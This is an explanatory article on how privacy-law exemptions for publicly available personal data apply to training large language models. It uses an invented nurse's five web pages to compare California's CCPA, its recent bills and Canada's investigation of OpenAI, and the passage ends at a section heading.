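# Exemptions for publicly available personal data and what frontier AI models learn about individuals

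## What "publicly available" means and how personal data reaches a model

Many privacy laws loosen or drop their rules on how organisations collect, use and share personal data when that data is "publicly available". These exemptions, or carve-outs, matter for artificial intelligence because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly on text from the open web, and much of that text is about people who never sought publicity. Developers, regulators and courts disagree about which web pages the carve-outs cover and what developers still owe the people described on them.

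Ruth Hallam is an invented example who makes the laws easier to compare, and she lives wherever the law under discussion applies. She is a hospital nurse and a private individual, meaning a living person who is not a public figure (where that line falls is disputed). Anyone who searches for her finds five pages. The first is a blog post she wrote about living with Crohn's disease, and the second is a court website's record of an old eviction. The third is a neighbourhood forum post in which a man from her street complains about her parking and gives her full name and address. This is a small case of doxxing, which means publishing identifying details about someone against their wishes. The fourth is her listing on a people-search site, a business that compiles addresses and phone numbers from many sources. The fifth is a local newspaper story about understaffing on her ward that quotes her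 by name.

### Personal data, and two senses of "public"

All five pages contain personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". As Reynolds points out in *The 'paradox' of publicly available data*, this definition has no exception for public information. It also doesn't require a name. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, includes data that identifies someone indirectly, through any means a person is reasonably likely to use. The neighbour's post would still contain Ruth's personal data if it had said only "the nurse at number 14". Ruth's own blog post is also subject to a stricter rule because it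 reveals a health condition, and the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies.

A page is "publicly accessible" if anyone on the internet can open it without a login or payment, as is true of all five pages. It is "publicly available" in the legal sense only if it meets the definition in a particular statute, which is often narrower. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leaked database posted on a forum, which anyone can read even though nobody lawfully made it available.

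Whether public data is exempt can also depend on who holds it. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig compare several US federal laws on this point. The privacy rule for financial institutions exempts most information that a firm reasonably believes to be lawfully public. The health privacy law, HIPAA, has no such exemption, so Ruth's diagnosis stays protected in her hospital's files even after she blogs about it.

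A court may seal or expunge a record years after a data broker copied it, and the copy keeps circulating. Reynolds therefore argues that exemptions should lapse once the reason for making the data public no longer applies. Such a lapse would come too late for a web page that a developer has already used for training.

### Four legal designs

Legislatures have dealt with public data in roughly four ways.

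- An exclusion places public data outside the law altogether, so that no duty or right applies to it. Oregon's act, for example, excludes data from government records and widely distributed media, along with anything a company reasonably takes the person to have lawfully made public, and IAPP's *Training AI on personal data scraped from the web*, from the privacy professionals' association, notes that most US state privacy laws have an exclusion.
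- A consent exception limited to listed sources lets an organisation skip asking for permission if the data comes from, say, a public registry or a newspaper. Canada's federal law and British Columbia's work this way, and social media is not on their lists.
- An exclusion limited to what the person published would free Ruth's blog post and leave the other four pages under the law. India's statute comes close, though it also frees data that somebody else had a legal duty to publish.
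- The European Union has no carve-out of this kind, but a balancing test. A developer can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that needs no consent, if it has a lawful and concrete interest, if it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and if Ruth's own interests do not outweigh it.

An exclusion removes more of Ruth's protection than a consent exception does. If a privacy law excludes the newspaper story, she cannot use that law to see, correct or delete the data a developer holds from the story. If the law only makes an exception to its consent requirement, the developer can use the story without asking her first, but must still have an appropriate purpose, keep the data reasonably accurate and answer her requests.

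The balancing test divides the five pages differently. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says that people who make data visible to everyone themselves are more likely to expect others to process it, which counts against Ruth on the blog post (leaving aside the separate rule on health data). It also suggests that developers leave out online directories where anyone can look up a name and address, since the people in them may not know they are listed. That would favour her on the people-search listing.

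The first three designs require somebody to know where a page came from, and two of them may require knowing who wrote it. A program that copies pages by the billion does not establish either fact. Hong and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk, cannot satisfy the Oregon standard, because whoever does the scraping has no reasonable basis for believing that the person made the data public. Their argument is strong for the forum post but weaker for the court record and the newspaper story, because a developer can recognise a court's or a newspaper's web address without knowing what Ruth intended.

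### From web page to answer

A law can apply, or an engineer can intervene, at several points between the neighbour's forum post and a chatbot's answer about Ruth. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the fullest public description of these points. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI refused the investigators access to its systems, so most of the engineering detail comes from the company itself.

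**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that follows links and saves what it finds. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot and also takes text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of more than 250 billion pages. Publicly accessible pages made up over 99% of the data for the first phase of training. The forum's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt, but Ruth has no say in it. The EDPB wants developers to respect such files, though Hong and colleagues describe them as not legally enforceable. If the neighbour deletes his post, copies may survive elsewhere. Hong and colleagues traced an image of a military document, which showed a social security number, to a social media account in the holder's own name. They then found the same image on a second site that the holder did not control.

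**Filtering.** The developer next cuts the raw crawl down to a training corpus, the text a model learns from. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it removed duplicates, pirated material and adult sites and, from GPT-4 onwards, certain sites designed as an index or collection of personal information. Ruth's people-search listing would probably be removed under that last category. The company did not screen out social media, and the investigators concluded that the data likely included discussion forums too, so the neighbour's post would probably stay. Because this filter sorts by type of site, it can discard a listing that an exclusion might have covered and keep a forum post that the same exclusion might not cover.

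**Masking.** Software can also replace names, addresses and other identifiers before training, so that the model does not learn them. The forum post would then enter the corpus as a complaint about an unnamed person's parking at an unnamed address. OpenAI developed a tool for this after GPT-4, and told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had applied the tool throughout the training of the models that powered ChatGPT at the time of the report. On a public benchmark, after some tuning on a sample of that benchmark, the tool caught 98–99% of identifiers and wrongly flagged 3–6% of text. Even a 1–2% miss rate leaves many identifiers in a corpus of trillions of words. The tool also has to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. OpenAI said that it uses context to do this, but some cases are hard, such as a nurse whom a newspaper quotes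 on hospital staffing.

**Pretraining** is the long first phase of training. The developer's software breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from those before it. After every prediction, the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. If masking missed the forum post, this training makes the model slightly more likely to follow "Ruth Hallam lives at number" with "14". The model keeps no copy of the page as such. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the influence of any one piece of data spreads through the weights and that it cannot isolate and remove that influence afterwards. The EDPB also accepts that, with present techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Developers can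 therefore honour a legal right to deletion much more easily before pretraining than after it.

**Training in refusals.** In a later phase called fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights further to favour the kind of answer those people preferred. OpenAI used this phase to teach its models to decline requests for private or sensitive facts, even those a search engine would provide, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Such a model should refuse to give Ruth's address. But the investigators found that OpenAI's definition of private information was narrower than the legal one, which includes opinions and rumours about a person, so the model might still repeat the neighbour's low opinion of Ruth. This training also makes the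 model less likely to give the address without necessarily erasing it.

Output filters are separate software that checks users' questions and the model's answers. OpenAI can put a person's name or other details on a blocklist, and ChatGPT then will not answer questions about those details or display them. The person has to know to ask for this and has to show that the information relates only to them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that showing this will often be impossible, for instance when several people share a name.

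Many chatbots can now retrieve web pages or files while they answer. A model that wasn't trained on a forum post can still find it in a search and repeat it. Masking personal data in the developer's training copy doesn't prevent this, because the live page is unchanged. Refusals and output filters can still stop the answer.

### Recalling and looking up

Memorization occurs when a model stores specific text or facts from its training data in a way that allows them to be reproduced. It includes reproducing a paragraph word for word and stating a fact, such as an address, in new wording. Researchers measure memorization with extraction attacks, which are tests that try to make a model output memorized training data. How much they find depends partly on how they measure it.

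When a chatbot gives Ruth's address correctly, the user may not be able to tell whether the model recalled it or looked it up. If the model looked it up, Ruth can ask the forum's moderators to remove the post, and the chatbot will stop giving her address once the search indexes have updated. If the model recalled it, removing the post doesn't change the weights, and she depends on the developer's refusals and filters until a new model replaces the old one.

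Turning off the search tool helps separate what a model learned in training from what it finds online, though not completely. A model can infer things about a person that no single page states, a risk the EDPB highlights, and it can also make up something plausible but false. A correct answer without search may therefore come from memory, inference or luck. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy in language models involves more than memorization, and treats gathering public data at the time of use as a separate danger, a form of surveillance available to anyone.

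There is disagreement about where the law should act. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, urges governments to regulate harmful outputs, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal information, and to leave training on public data largely unregulated. The law review article *The Great Scrape* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that scraping breaches almost every principle of privacy law and that public availability should not excuse it. Retrieval supports ITIF's view, because a rule about training does not cover what a model looks up when someone asks it a question. *The Great Scrape*'s view is supported by the difficulty of removing information from a model's weights, and by the fact that a blocklist works only for people who know about it and can prove who they are.

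Neither argument settles how much the carve-outs matter. Under the same exclusion, one developer could mask Ruth Hallam's name in her five pages while another trained on everything. Developers under different laws could also run the same filters and end up with models that give much the same answers. The legal cases and the technical evidence have to show whether the carve-out or something else determines what a model can say about her.

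## California: public data left outside the privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents find out what personal information a company holds about them, correct it, have it deleted and stop its sale. It applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state and pass a size threshold, such as annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation), so it covers the large AI developers. But its definition of "personal information" excludes anything "publicly available", so Ruth Hallam has none of these rights over the publicly available material a developer holds about her. The phrase covered only government records when the legislature passed the act in 2018, but it now covers much of the open web.

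### From government records to the open web

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), a legislative bill analysis, quotes the successive versions of the definition. The 2018 text excluded information lawfully available from federal, state or local government records, unless a company used it for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the government kept or published it. Under that condition, Ruth could have argued that a court posts eviction records so that people can follow its work, and that training a chatbot is a different purpose. But the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 874* (2019) deleted the condition, and the deletion took effect with the CCPA itself in January 2020, so the argument was never available to her.

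In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that strengthened the act in several ways. It created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (now known as CalPrivacy), and let people limit what companies do with sensitive information such as health data or immigration status. It also added two categories to the exclusion:

- information that a company "has a reasonable basis to believe" the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public;
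- information that the person disclosed to somebody else, who then made it available, if the person had not restricted it to a specific audience.

The measure applied the exclusion to sensitive information too, so a diagnosis loses its extra protection once the patient publishes it.

The additions were meant for things people post on social media, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but their wording covers more. Under the first addition, a company that is wrong about whether Ruth published something can still treat it as public if its mistake was reasonable. Consumer Reports, the consumer group, told the committee that under the second, anything a person gives to a single company is arguably public unless she tells that company not to share it, a reading that "could potentially swallow the whole of CCPA". The group also thinks this reading conflicts with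 the rest of the act, which gives people a right to stop companies from sharing their data, so a court might well reject it. Business associations defend the category with milder examples, such as a professional body's member directory or a conference's list of speakers.

### Matters of public concern, and faceprints

Proposition 24 added another exclusion, for "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern". This exclusion can apply even if the information was never public. The act doesn't define public concern, but the wording closely follows free-speech case law. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment serves an interest of the highest order.

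Truthfulness is the most important condition for a chatbot. A true statement that Ruth criticised staffing on her ward probably qualifies, but a made-up statement that she lost her nursing licence does not, even if it would be newsworthy if true.

The law has treated biometric information differently since 2018, and does not count it as publicly available if a company collects it without the person's knowledge. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which contains the current definitions, describes biometric information as physical or behavioural characteristics that somebody uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. It includes images of a face from which software can extract a faceprint, a numerical template for recognising that face. If the newspaper had printed Ruth's photograph and a company had turned it into a faceprint without telling her, the faceprint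 would be personal information even though anyone could see the photograph.

This limit depends on Ruth's knowledge, not her consent, so a company that told her what it was doing could try to rely on the exclusion for publicly available information. The limit also doesn't restrict the public-concern exclusion. And a developer that used the photograph to train an image generator, without intending to identify anyone, could argue that it had collected no biometric information.

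### Ruth's five pages

The table compares the status of Ruth's pages under the 2018 text, the present law and SB 435, a bill that would have narrowed the exclusion but failed in 2026. "Covered" means the page contains personal information under the act.

| Page | 2018 text | Since Proposition 24 | Under SB 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post about Crohn's disease | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
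| Court record of the eviction | Excluded for compatible uses only | Excluded | Excluded |
| Neighbour's forum post | Covered | Disputed | Probably covered |
| People-search listing | Covered, except details from government records | Partly excluded, partly disputed | Covered, except details from government records or other public sources |
| Newspaper story | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |

The blog post, the court record and the newspaper story clearly fall outside the present privacy law. Ruth published the blog post herself, a court published the record, and newspapers are widely distributed media. The story may also qualify as a matter of public concern because it is about hospital staffing.

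The forum post is harder to classify because Ruth didn't write it. A developer could say that a forum is widely distributed media, a term the definition leaves unexplained. It could also invoke the last category by saying that Ruth had told the neighbour her name and address without asking him to keep them private. That may be true if she introduced herself when she moved in, but not if he read her name on a parcel. The last category also can't apply to his complaint about her parking, because he observed that himself. The same post could therefore contain some excluded facts and some covered ones, and a crawler couldn't distinguish them from the text alone.

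The people-search listing also mixes sources. An address from a property register is a government record, but a phone number Ruth once gave to a shop is excluded only under the broad reading that worries Consumer Reports.

Coverage would also protect Ruth less in California than in Europe. The CCPA generally doesn't require a company to get consent or identify a legal ground before it collects personal information. Even if the CCPA covers the forum post, a developer may still train on it, but must give notice, keep its use reasonably necessary and proportionate, and answer Ruth's requests. So the exclusion mostly removes rights she would exercise after collection, and repealing it would not by itself keep her name out of a training corpus.

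The act counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to create a profile of someone. California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that this holds even for inferences from public records, which the act excludes. If a company used the eviction record to label Ruth a credit risk, she could ask to see the label but not the record.

### AB 1008: from scraped pages to AI systems

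None of the three categories depends on how a company copied a page. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, tried to change this in 2024 with AB 1008. Under the version of the bill described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* (2024), anything that a company gathered from websites by "automated mass data extraction techniques" would not have counted as publicly available. Ruth's blog post and eviction record would then have been personal information when a developer scraped them from the web. The newspaper story might still have been exempt as a matter of public concern.

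Bauer-Kahan's main argument was about data breaches. Stolen records covering hundreds of millions of people had ended up online, and models trained on web text could repeat them. The existing definition already dealt with much of this problem, because a stolen database has not been lawfully made available. But someone scraping the web can't easily tell a stolen address from a lawfully published one. A rule about the method of collection would have made that distinction unnecessary.

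Industry associations replied that information in the public domain doesn't become private because a machine reads it, and that the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee protects people's right to receive and pass on such information. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the provision. The final text keeps all three categories of public data and became law on 28 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1008*.

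Under the clause that survived, personal information can now exist in "abstract digital formats", which include AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". An earlier draft named a model's weights. The associations objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that companies could not carry out access or deletion requests on them. Bauer-Kahan compared a language model to a .zip file because a company could compress people's data into a model and hand the model to a buyer. The compromise wording avoids the disagreement by referring to what a system can output rather than what its weights contain.

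CalPrivacy's staff thought the clause only restated existing law. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo to the agency's board, Mahoney (2024) wrote that people's rights to see, correct and delete personal information already applied to information inside AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit policy group, was less sure how this would work. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that neither the bill nor the CCPA defines an AI system, a term that could mean the model alone or the whole product around it.

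If the system is the whole product, a developer might satisfy a deletion request by blocking Ruth's address from the output. If it is the model, the developer would have to change the weights, which OpenAI says it cannot do for a single item. The Future of Privacy Forum also noted the Hamburg data protection authority's preliminary view that large language models don't store personal data.

On either reading, the clause does not change the exclusion. Under it, personal information remains personal information inside a model, but Ruth's eviction record was not personal information before training and does not become personal information afterwards.

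### SB 435: the attempt to narrow the definition

State senator Aisha Wahab tried to change the definition. Her first version of SB 435, in 2025, would have kept sensitive information under the law even when it was public, so it would have protected Ruth's blog post about her illness again. The Senate passed it 39–0, but it failed in the Assembly's privacy committee by 7 votes to 5, short of the majority it needed. The committee allowed another attempt.

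Senator Wahab's rewrite of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) would have removed the exemption for data passed on by someone else. It would also have deleted the words that let a company rely on a reasonable belief that the person or the media had lawfully made the data public. The exemption would then have depended on whether they actually had.

Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, recommended that CalPrivacy support the bill. Mahoney argued that people share data with companies hundreds of times a day and rarely get a real chance to restrict its later use, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want. Mahoney also objected that a company could escape the act simply by asserting a belief. This somewhat overstates how easy the current test is to meet, because the belief needs a reasonable basis,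 which indiscriminate scraping may not provide.

The business associations answered that companies often cannot find out how information became public, which sometimes happened years earlier. They said a company could break the law under SB 435 because of something it had no way of knowing, such as an agency's mistaken release of a record. Consumer Reports agreed that this would happen but found it acceptable, because it counted honest errors in handling data as errors too.

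Another of their objections applies especially to AI training. To decide which public data the law now protected, a company would have to work out whom each item was about, which means linking pieces of text to real people. Under another provision of the CCPA, companies do not have to make such links. A developer with trillions of words of web text has no file on Ruth Hallam and, on this argument, would have to create one to respect her rights. Masking tools weaken the argument, because they can remove a name and an address without establishing whose they are. A request from Ruth to see everything the developer holds about her is harder to handle, because answering it does require a search for her.

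According to LegiScan's *CA SB435*, the privacy committee approved the new version 9 to 6 in June 2026, but on 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, held it without sending it to a floor vote. The two-year session ended that month, so another attempt needs a new bill. Even if SB 435 had passed, three of Ruth's five pages would have stayed outside the act. Wahab was mainly targeting data brokers, companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with, especially those that sell to immigration authorities.

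### SB 923: deleting what a company got elsewhere

The committee passed SB 923, which also concerns data that companies obtain from third parties, on the same day it stopped SB 435. Until the end of 2026, the CCPA's deletion right covers only information that a company collected from the person it describes. A developer that copied the neighbour's post took it from a forum rather than from Ruth, so she could not demand its deletion even if all of it counted as personal information.

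SB 923 closes a gap in California's deletion right by extending it to personal information that a company collected about a consumer from any source. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 27 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), an announcement by CalPrivacy, the bill's sponsor.

A company may keep a record of the request and the minimum data it needs to make sure the information stays deleted. CalPrivacy calls this a suppression list. For an AI developer, the list could matter more than the deletion, because the next crawl may well collect the forum post again. The developer could keep Ruth's name and address on the list and remove matching text before each new round of training. Shared names would cause the same problem as they do for chatbots' blocklists.

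The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 923* (2026) quotes business groups' request that companies be allowed to comply by no longer using the data for most purposes, instead of deleting it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected this in their analysis of the bill, also titled *SB 923* (2026), because voters had given people separate rights to deletion and to stop the sale of their data. Developers may still face a version of this choice. They can delete a page from a stored corpus, but for a model they have already trained, the practical measure is to stop it from using what it learned. It is unclear how regulators will treat this under AB 1008's wording. The decision lies mainly with CalPrivacy and the attorney general because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

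The new right still covers only data that meets the law's definition of "personal information". When the legislature approved the bill, CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) described it as covering "all non-exempt personal information", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the exclusions from the definition a significant remaining loophole. From January, Ruth can ask a developer to delete the forum post, but the developer can argue that the post is public and therefore exempt. The developer can refuse to delete her blog post, the eviction record or the newspaper story without having to dispute whether they are public.

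Ruth can do a little more about the people-search site. Under a separate law, the Delete Act, she can use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers have had to honour these requests since August 2026. The requests already cover data that brokers didn't collect from her. Another new law, AB 883, requires brokers to check for requests every 30 days instead of every 45, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the Delete Act uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, so a broker may keep the parts of her listing that come from government records. A developer that scraped the listing before the broker removed it keeps its copy until Ruth makes a separate request.

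### Other states and Congress

Virginia's law excludes close equivalents of all three California categories, including information from a person to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience. States differ more on deletion. Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already gave people the wider deletion right that SB 923 brings to California, but there too the right covers only what each state's law counts as personal data.

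Since July 2026, Connecticut has instead required companies covered by its privacy act to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Customers of an ordinary business could learn from the notice that their data may end up in a model. The notice would help Ruth less, because a general statement doesn't tell her whether a developer has used any of her pages, and because Connecticut also excludes publicly available information from "personal data". A developer that trained only on excluded pages could arguably answer no. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data documentation, has a similar problem. It requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information, but it uses the CCPA's definition.

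The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), a bill in the House of Representatives, would set national rules on consumer data. If Congress enacted such a law and it displaced the state acts, its definition of public data would determine Ruth's rights in all fifty states, and a California bill like SB 435 could no longer change them.

### Free speech, innovation and obscurity

The constitutional argument for the exclusion starts from the premise that collecting and sharing facts is speech. Opponents of SB 435 relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records that showed which drugs doctors prescribed. They argued that once information has lawfully become public, the state may restrict its use only for a compelling reason and by narrow means, and that a general interest in consumer privacy is not enough.

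The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that *Sorrell* had little bearing on the bill. Vermont had barred sales of the records to drug companies for marketing while allowing sales for other uses, such as educational communications, so the law favoured some speakers and messages over others. The committee thought SB 435 did neither. This distinction is convincing on viewpoint but weaker on content, because the CCPA applies only to information about identifiable people and exempts matters of public concern, and a judge has to examine the content of the information to apply either rule. SB 435 never became law, so no court has ruled on its wording.

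SB 435 left the public-concern exclusion in place, which would probably have made its narrower definition easier to defend, because news reporting would have kept its strongest protection. The data the bill would have brought back under the act, such as a home address on a people-search site, is less central to free-speech law. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a defamation case, the Supreme Court gave less protection to a credit report sent to a few subscribers because the report was not about a matter of public concern. Ruth's listing resembles that report more than it does the story about her ward. Her eviction record is a harder case, because the Court has repeatedly protected the publication of facts from open court files.

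The innovation argument is about cost and feasibility. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that companies might have less reason to develop models in California if deletion rights applied to the models themselves. The associations that opposed SB 435 said that their members had spent years building systems to separate public from personal data and would have to redo the work. These concerns count in favour of ITIF's proposal to regulate harmful outputs instead of training.

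*The Great Scrape*, by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that the exclusion rests on a mistake about privacy. Solove and Hartzog think scraping breaches principles that include consent, transparency, limits on new purposes, data minimisation and individual control. Ruth wrote her blog post for other people with Crohn's disease. A developer copies it for a purpose she never considered, without telling her, and takes billions of other pages whether or not it needs them. These objections apply even though anyone could read the post. Solove and Hartzog accept that scraping also makes web search, archives and research possible, and they don't propose an outright ban.

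This rests on an argument about obscurity, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted from Solove's other work. Most facts about private individuals are safe in practice because finding them takes effort, even though nobody has hidden them. To learn of Ruth's eviction, a stranger once had to know which court to search and have a reason to look. Collecting such records and making them easy to find makes them less private, even though each was already open to the public. The industry associations treat information as public once it has been published, while Solove thinks it can be public to different degrees, a distinction the CCPA's definition does not make.

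Solove's argument is less persuasive about some acts of training than about compilation and retrieval. A chatbot that finds the eviction record for Ruth's next landlord does far more to reduce her obscurity than a model that reads the record once and can't repeat it. California's exclusion applies to outputs as well as to training, because excluded information is not personal information at any stage. The CCPA therefore gives Ruth no right to object when the chatbot tells the landlord about the eviction. A policy of leaving training alone and controlling harmful answers would need a rule that the act doesn't contain, which weakens any support the difference between training and retrieval might seem to give ITIF's proposal.

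## Canada: the investigation of ChatGPT's training data

Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), exempts far less public data than California's. It waives only the consent requirement for such data, and only when the data comes from a short list of sources. On 6 May 2026 four regulators reported on whether OpenAI had complied with this law and three provincial ones when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the company had collected too much personal information and lacked valid consent for it. OpenAI made little use of the exception for public data, so it played a small part in the case. Most of the argument was about what counts as consent and about the masking tool that OpenAI developed later.

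### How the regulators investigated

In April 2023 the federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. A month later it replaced that case with a wider investigation, run jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They took written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed employees and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory, as ordinary users, between November 2023 and May 2024.

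OpenAI would not let the investigators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so they never saw the training corpus. They could still conclude that it contained personal information, because OpenAI admitted this. But they had to rely on the company's account of what it had filtered out, and they could not verify that over 99% of the pretraining data came from the public web.

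Some of what OpenAI told the regulators went against its own interest, which makes it easier to believe. The company confirmed that its training data included social media, websites aimed at children and sites that might hold sensitive information about other vulnerable groups. It said that models need informal writing to learn how people talk, and that any personal information in the corpus was "incidental" to collecting varied text. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had not sought out particular people, but they rejected the word "incidental" because a corpus of trillions of words from such sources had to include a great deal about people's health, their children and their opinions of one another.

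Besides requiring consent, Canadian law allows a company to collect personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and only as much as those purposes justify. The regulators agreed that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose and that it takes a lot of text, but they objected to collecting so much sensitive material with so few safeguards. As evidence that OpenAI could have done better, they pointed to the masking tool, which the company described to them after reading their preliminary findings.

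### The consent exception

PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta laws all have an exception for "publicly available" personal information, and regulations under each law define the term. PIPEDA's exception does not cover social media or professional profiles. British Columbia's covers directories, registries and publications. Alberta's covers information in a publication only if it is reasonable to assume that the person provided it.

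Most scraped pages don't come from a listed source. Alberta's condition is a further problem because crawlers also collect what people write about each other, so a developer can't assume that the person described supplied the information. The regulators also counted the change of purpose against OpenAI, since people had posted the material for reasons unrelated to training a model. Canada requires a page to fit a listed category, whereas a developer in California needs only a reasonable belief that the person or the media made the page public.

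OpenAI had not specifically claimed the exception for its web data. Late in the investigation, it suggested that articles it licenses from publishers such as the Guardian and News Corp might qualify. The regulators answered that licensed data made up less than 1% of the total and that OpenAI's sources were too varied for the exception to apply generally. This rules out a blanket exception, but it doesn't show that any particular newspaper article falls outside the exception.

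### Did people consent by implication?

OpenAI mainly argued that it had implied consent, meaning agreement inferred from the circumstances. It said that AI models bring large benefits and need large amounts of text, that it could not identify and notify everyone in an unsorted corpus, and that its privacy policy and filters gave people enough notice and protection. However, the regulators' guidelines generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

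OpenAI argued that a dataset's size does not make it sensitive. It added that its processing was not intrusive, because it did not organise the text by person and converted words into numerical tokens before training. The regulators replied that unmasked text from forums, comment sections and social media necessarily included medical, financial and political details. OpenAI's point about organisation has some weight, since it is hard to look people up in a corpus without an index. Its point about tokens has little weight, because a model can learn a named person's diagnosis from tokens.

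OpenAI also argued that people expect others to crawl what they post. It cited an Alberta court's remark, in a case about the face-search company Clearview AI, that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index the material. The regulators agreed that such people can expect less privacy, but said they can still expect some. A search engine leads readers to an existing page, whereas ChatGPT composed new text, some of it false. Many of the posts were years old when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the people who wrote them could not have foreseen it or known to opt out. They also lost control of what they had written, because editing or deleting a profile doesn't change the scraped copy.

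The argument from expectations is even weaker for posts by third parties. OpenAI said it could reasonably assume that anything on the open web had been lawfully published, and that other laws offered remedies if it hadn't been. The regulators answered that people may not even know that a post about them exists. Also, even if the neighbour broke no law when he posted Ruth's address, that wouldn't show that Ruth had agreed to anything.

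Finally, the regulators considered whether people had a choice. A company can insist on consent only for information that is integral to its service, and ChatGPT does not depend on any one person's data. OpenAI said that people can ask it to filter their information out of future training. But they have to know about the option, OpenAI has to be able to match them to the data, and it has already collected the information by the time they ask. OpenAI's claim that it needs text in bulk doesn't justify denying people a choice, because a model would lose almost nothing if Ruth's five pages were missing.

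### Ruth's five pages

The table shows how this reasoning applies to Ruth's pages, assuming they entered a corpus unmasked. The regulators did not rule on individual pages, so several entries are estimates. The Quebec column follows that province's different rules, discussed later.

| Page | Federal consent exception | Implied consent | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post about Crohn's disease | Doubtful | No: health information | Covered; Ruth must have been properly informed |
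| Court record of the eviction | Probably not: unrelated purpose | Unlikely | Covered, unless another law makes the record public |
| Neighbour's forum post | No | No: somebody else posted it | Covered; needs Ruth's consent |
| People-search listing | No | No: somebody else compiled it | Covered; needs Ruth's consent |
| Newspaper story | Probably, for what she told the reporter | Unlikely for the rest | Probably excluded as journalism |

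The newspaper story is the most likely to qualify for the exception because Ruth gave the reporter her quotes. She also wrote the blog post, but a personal blog may not count as a publication, and the regulators read the exception narrowly for scraped material in general.

Canada's federal regulation exempts court records from the consent rule only for uses that relate directly to the reason the information appears in them. Because of this condition, the eviction record probably still falls under the consent rule. California dropped a similar condition.

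The federal exception would remove only the requirement to get Ruth's consent before using the newspaper story. Quebec's law excludes journalism, so she may have no rights over the story there.

### The masking tool

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without the tool that it says it has used to mask personal information in the training data for their successors. It has since retired both models. The tool is meant to mask a private individual's name and phone number. For a public figure, it is meant to mask a home address or personal phone number but keep a business address or business number. It leaves opinions and descriptions in place but removes the identifiers that connect them to someone.

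OpenAI reported 98–99% recall (the share of real identifiers that the tool catches) and 3–6% false positives on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of synthetic texts with the personal details marked. It also compared the tool's decisions with those of professional annotators on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts. It reported close agreement, and much better results than the outside filter it had used before.

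In a corpus with one billion identifiers, the tool would miss 20 million at 98% recall and 10 million at 99%. The risk to one person also grows with the number of pages that contain their information. If the tool has a 2% chance of missing an address each time, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In practice the misses would probably cluster, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual name once is likely to fail again. A few people would then hardly be masked at all, even though most would be almost completely masked.

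#### The public version

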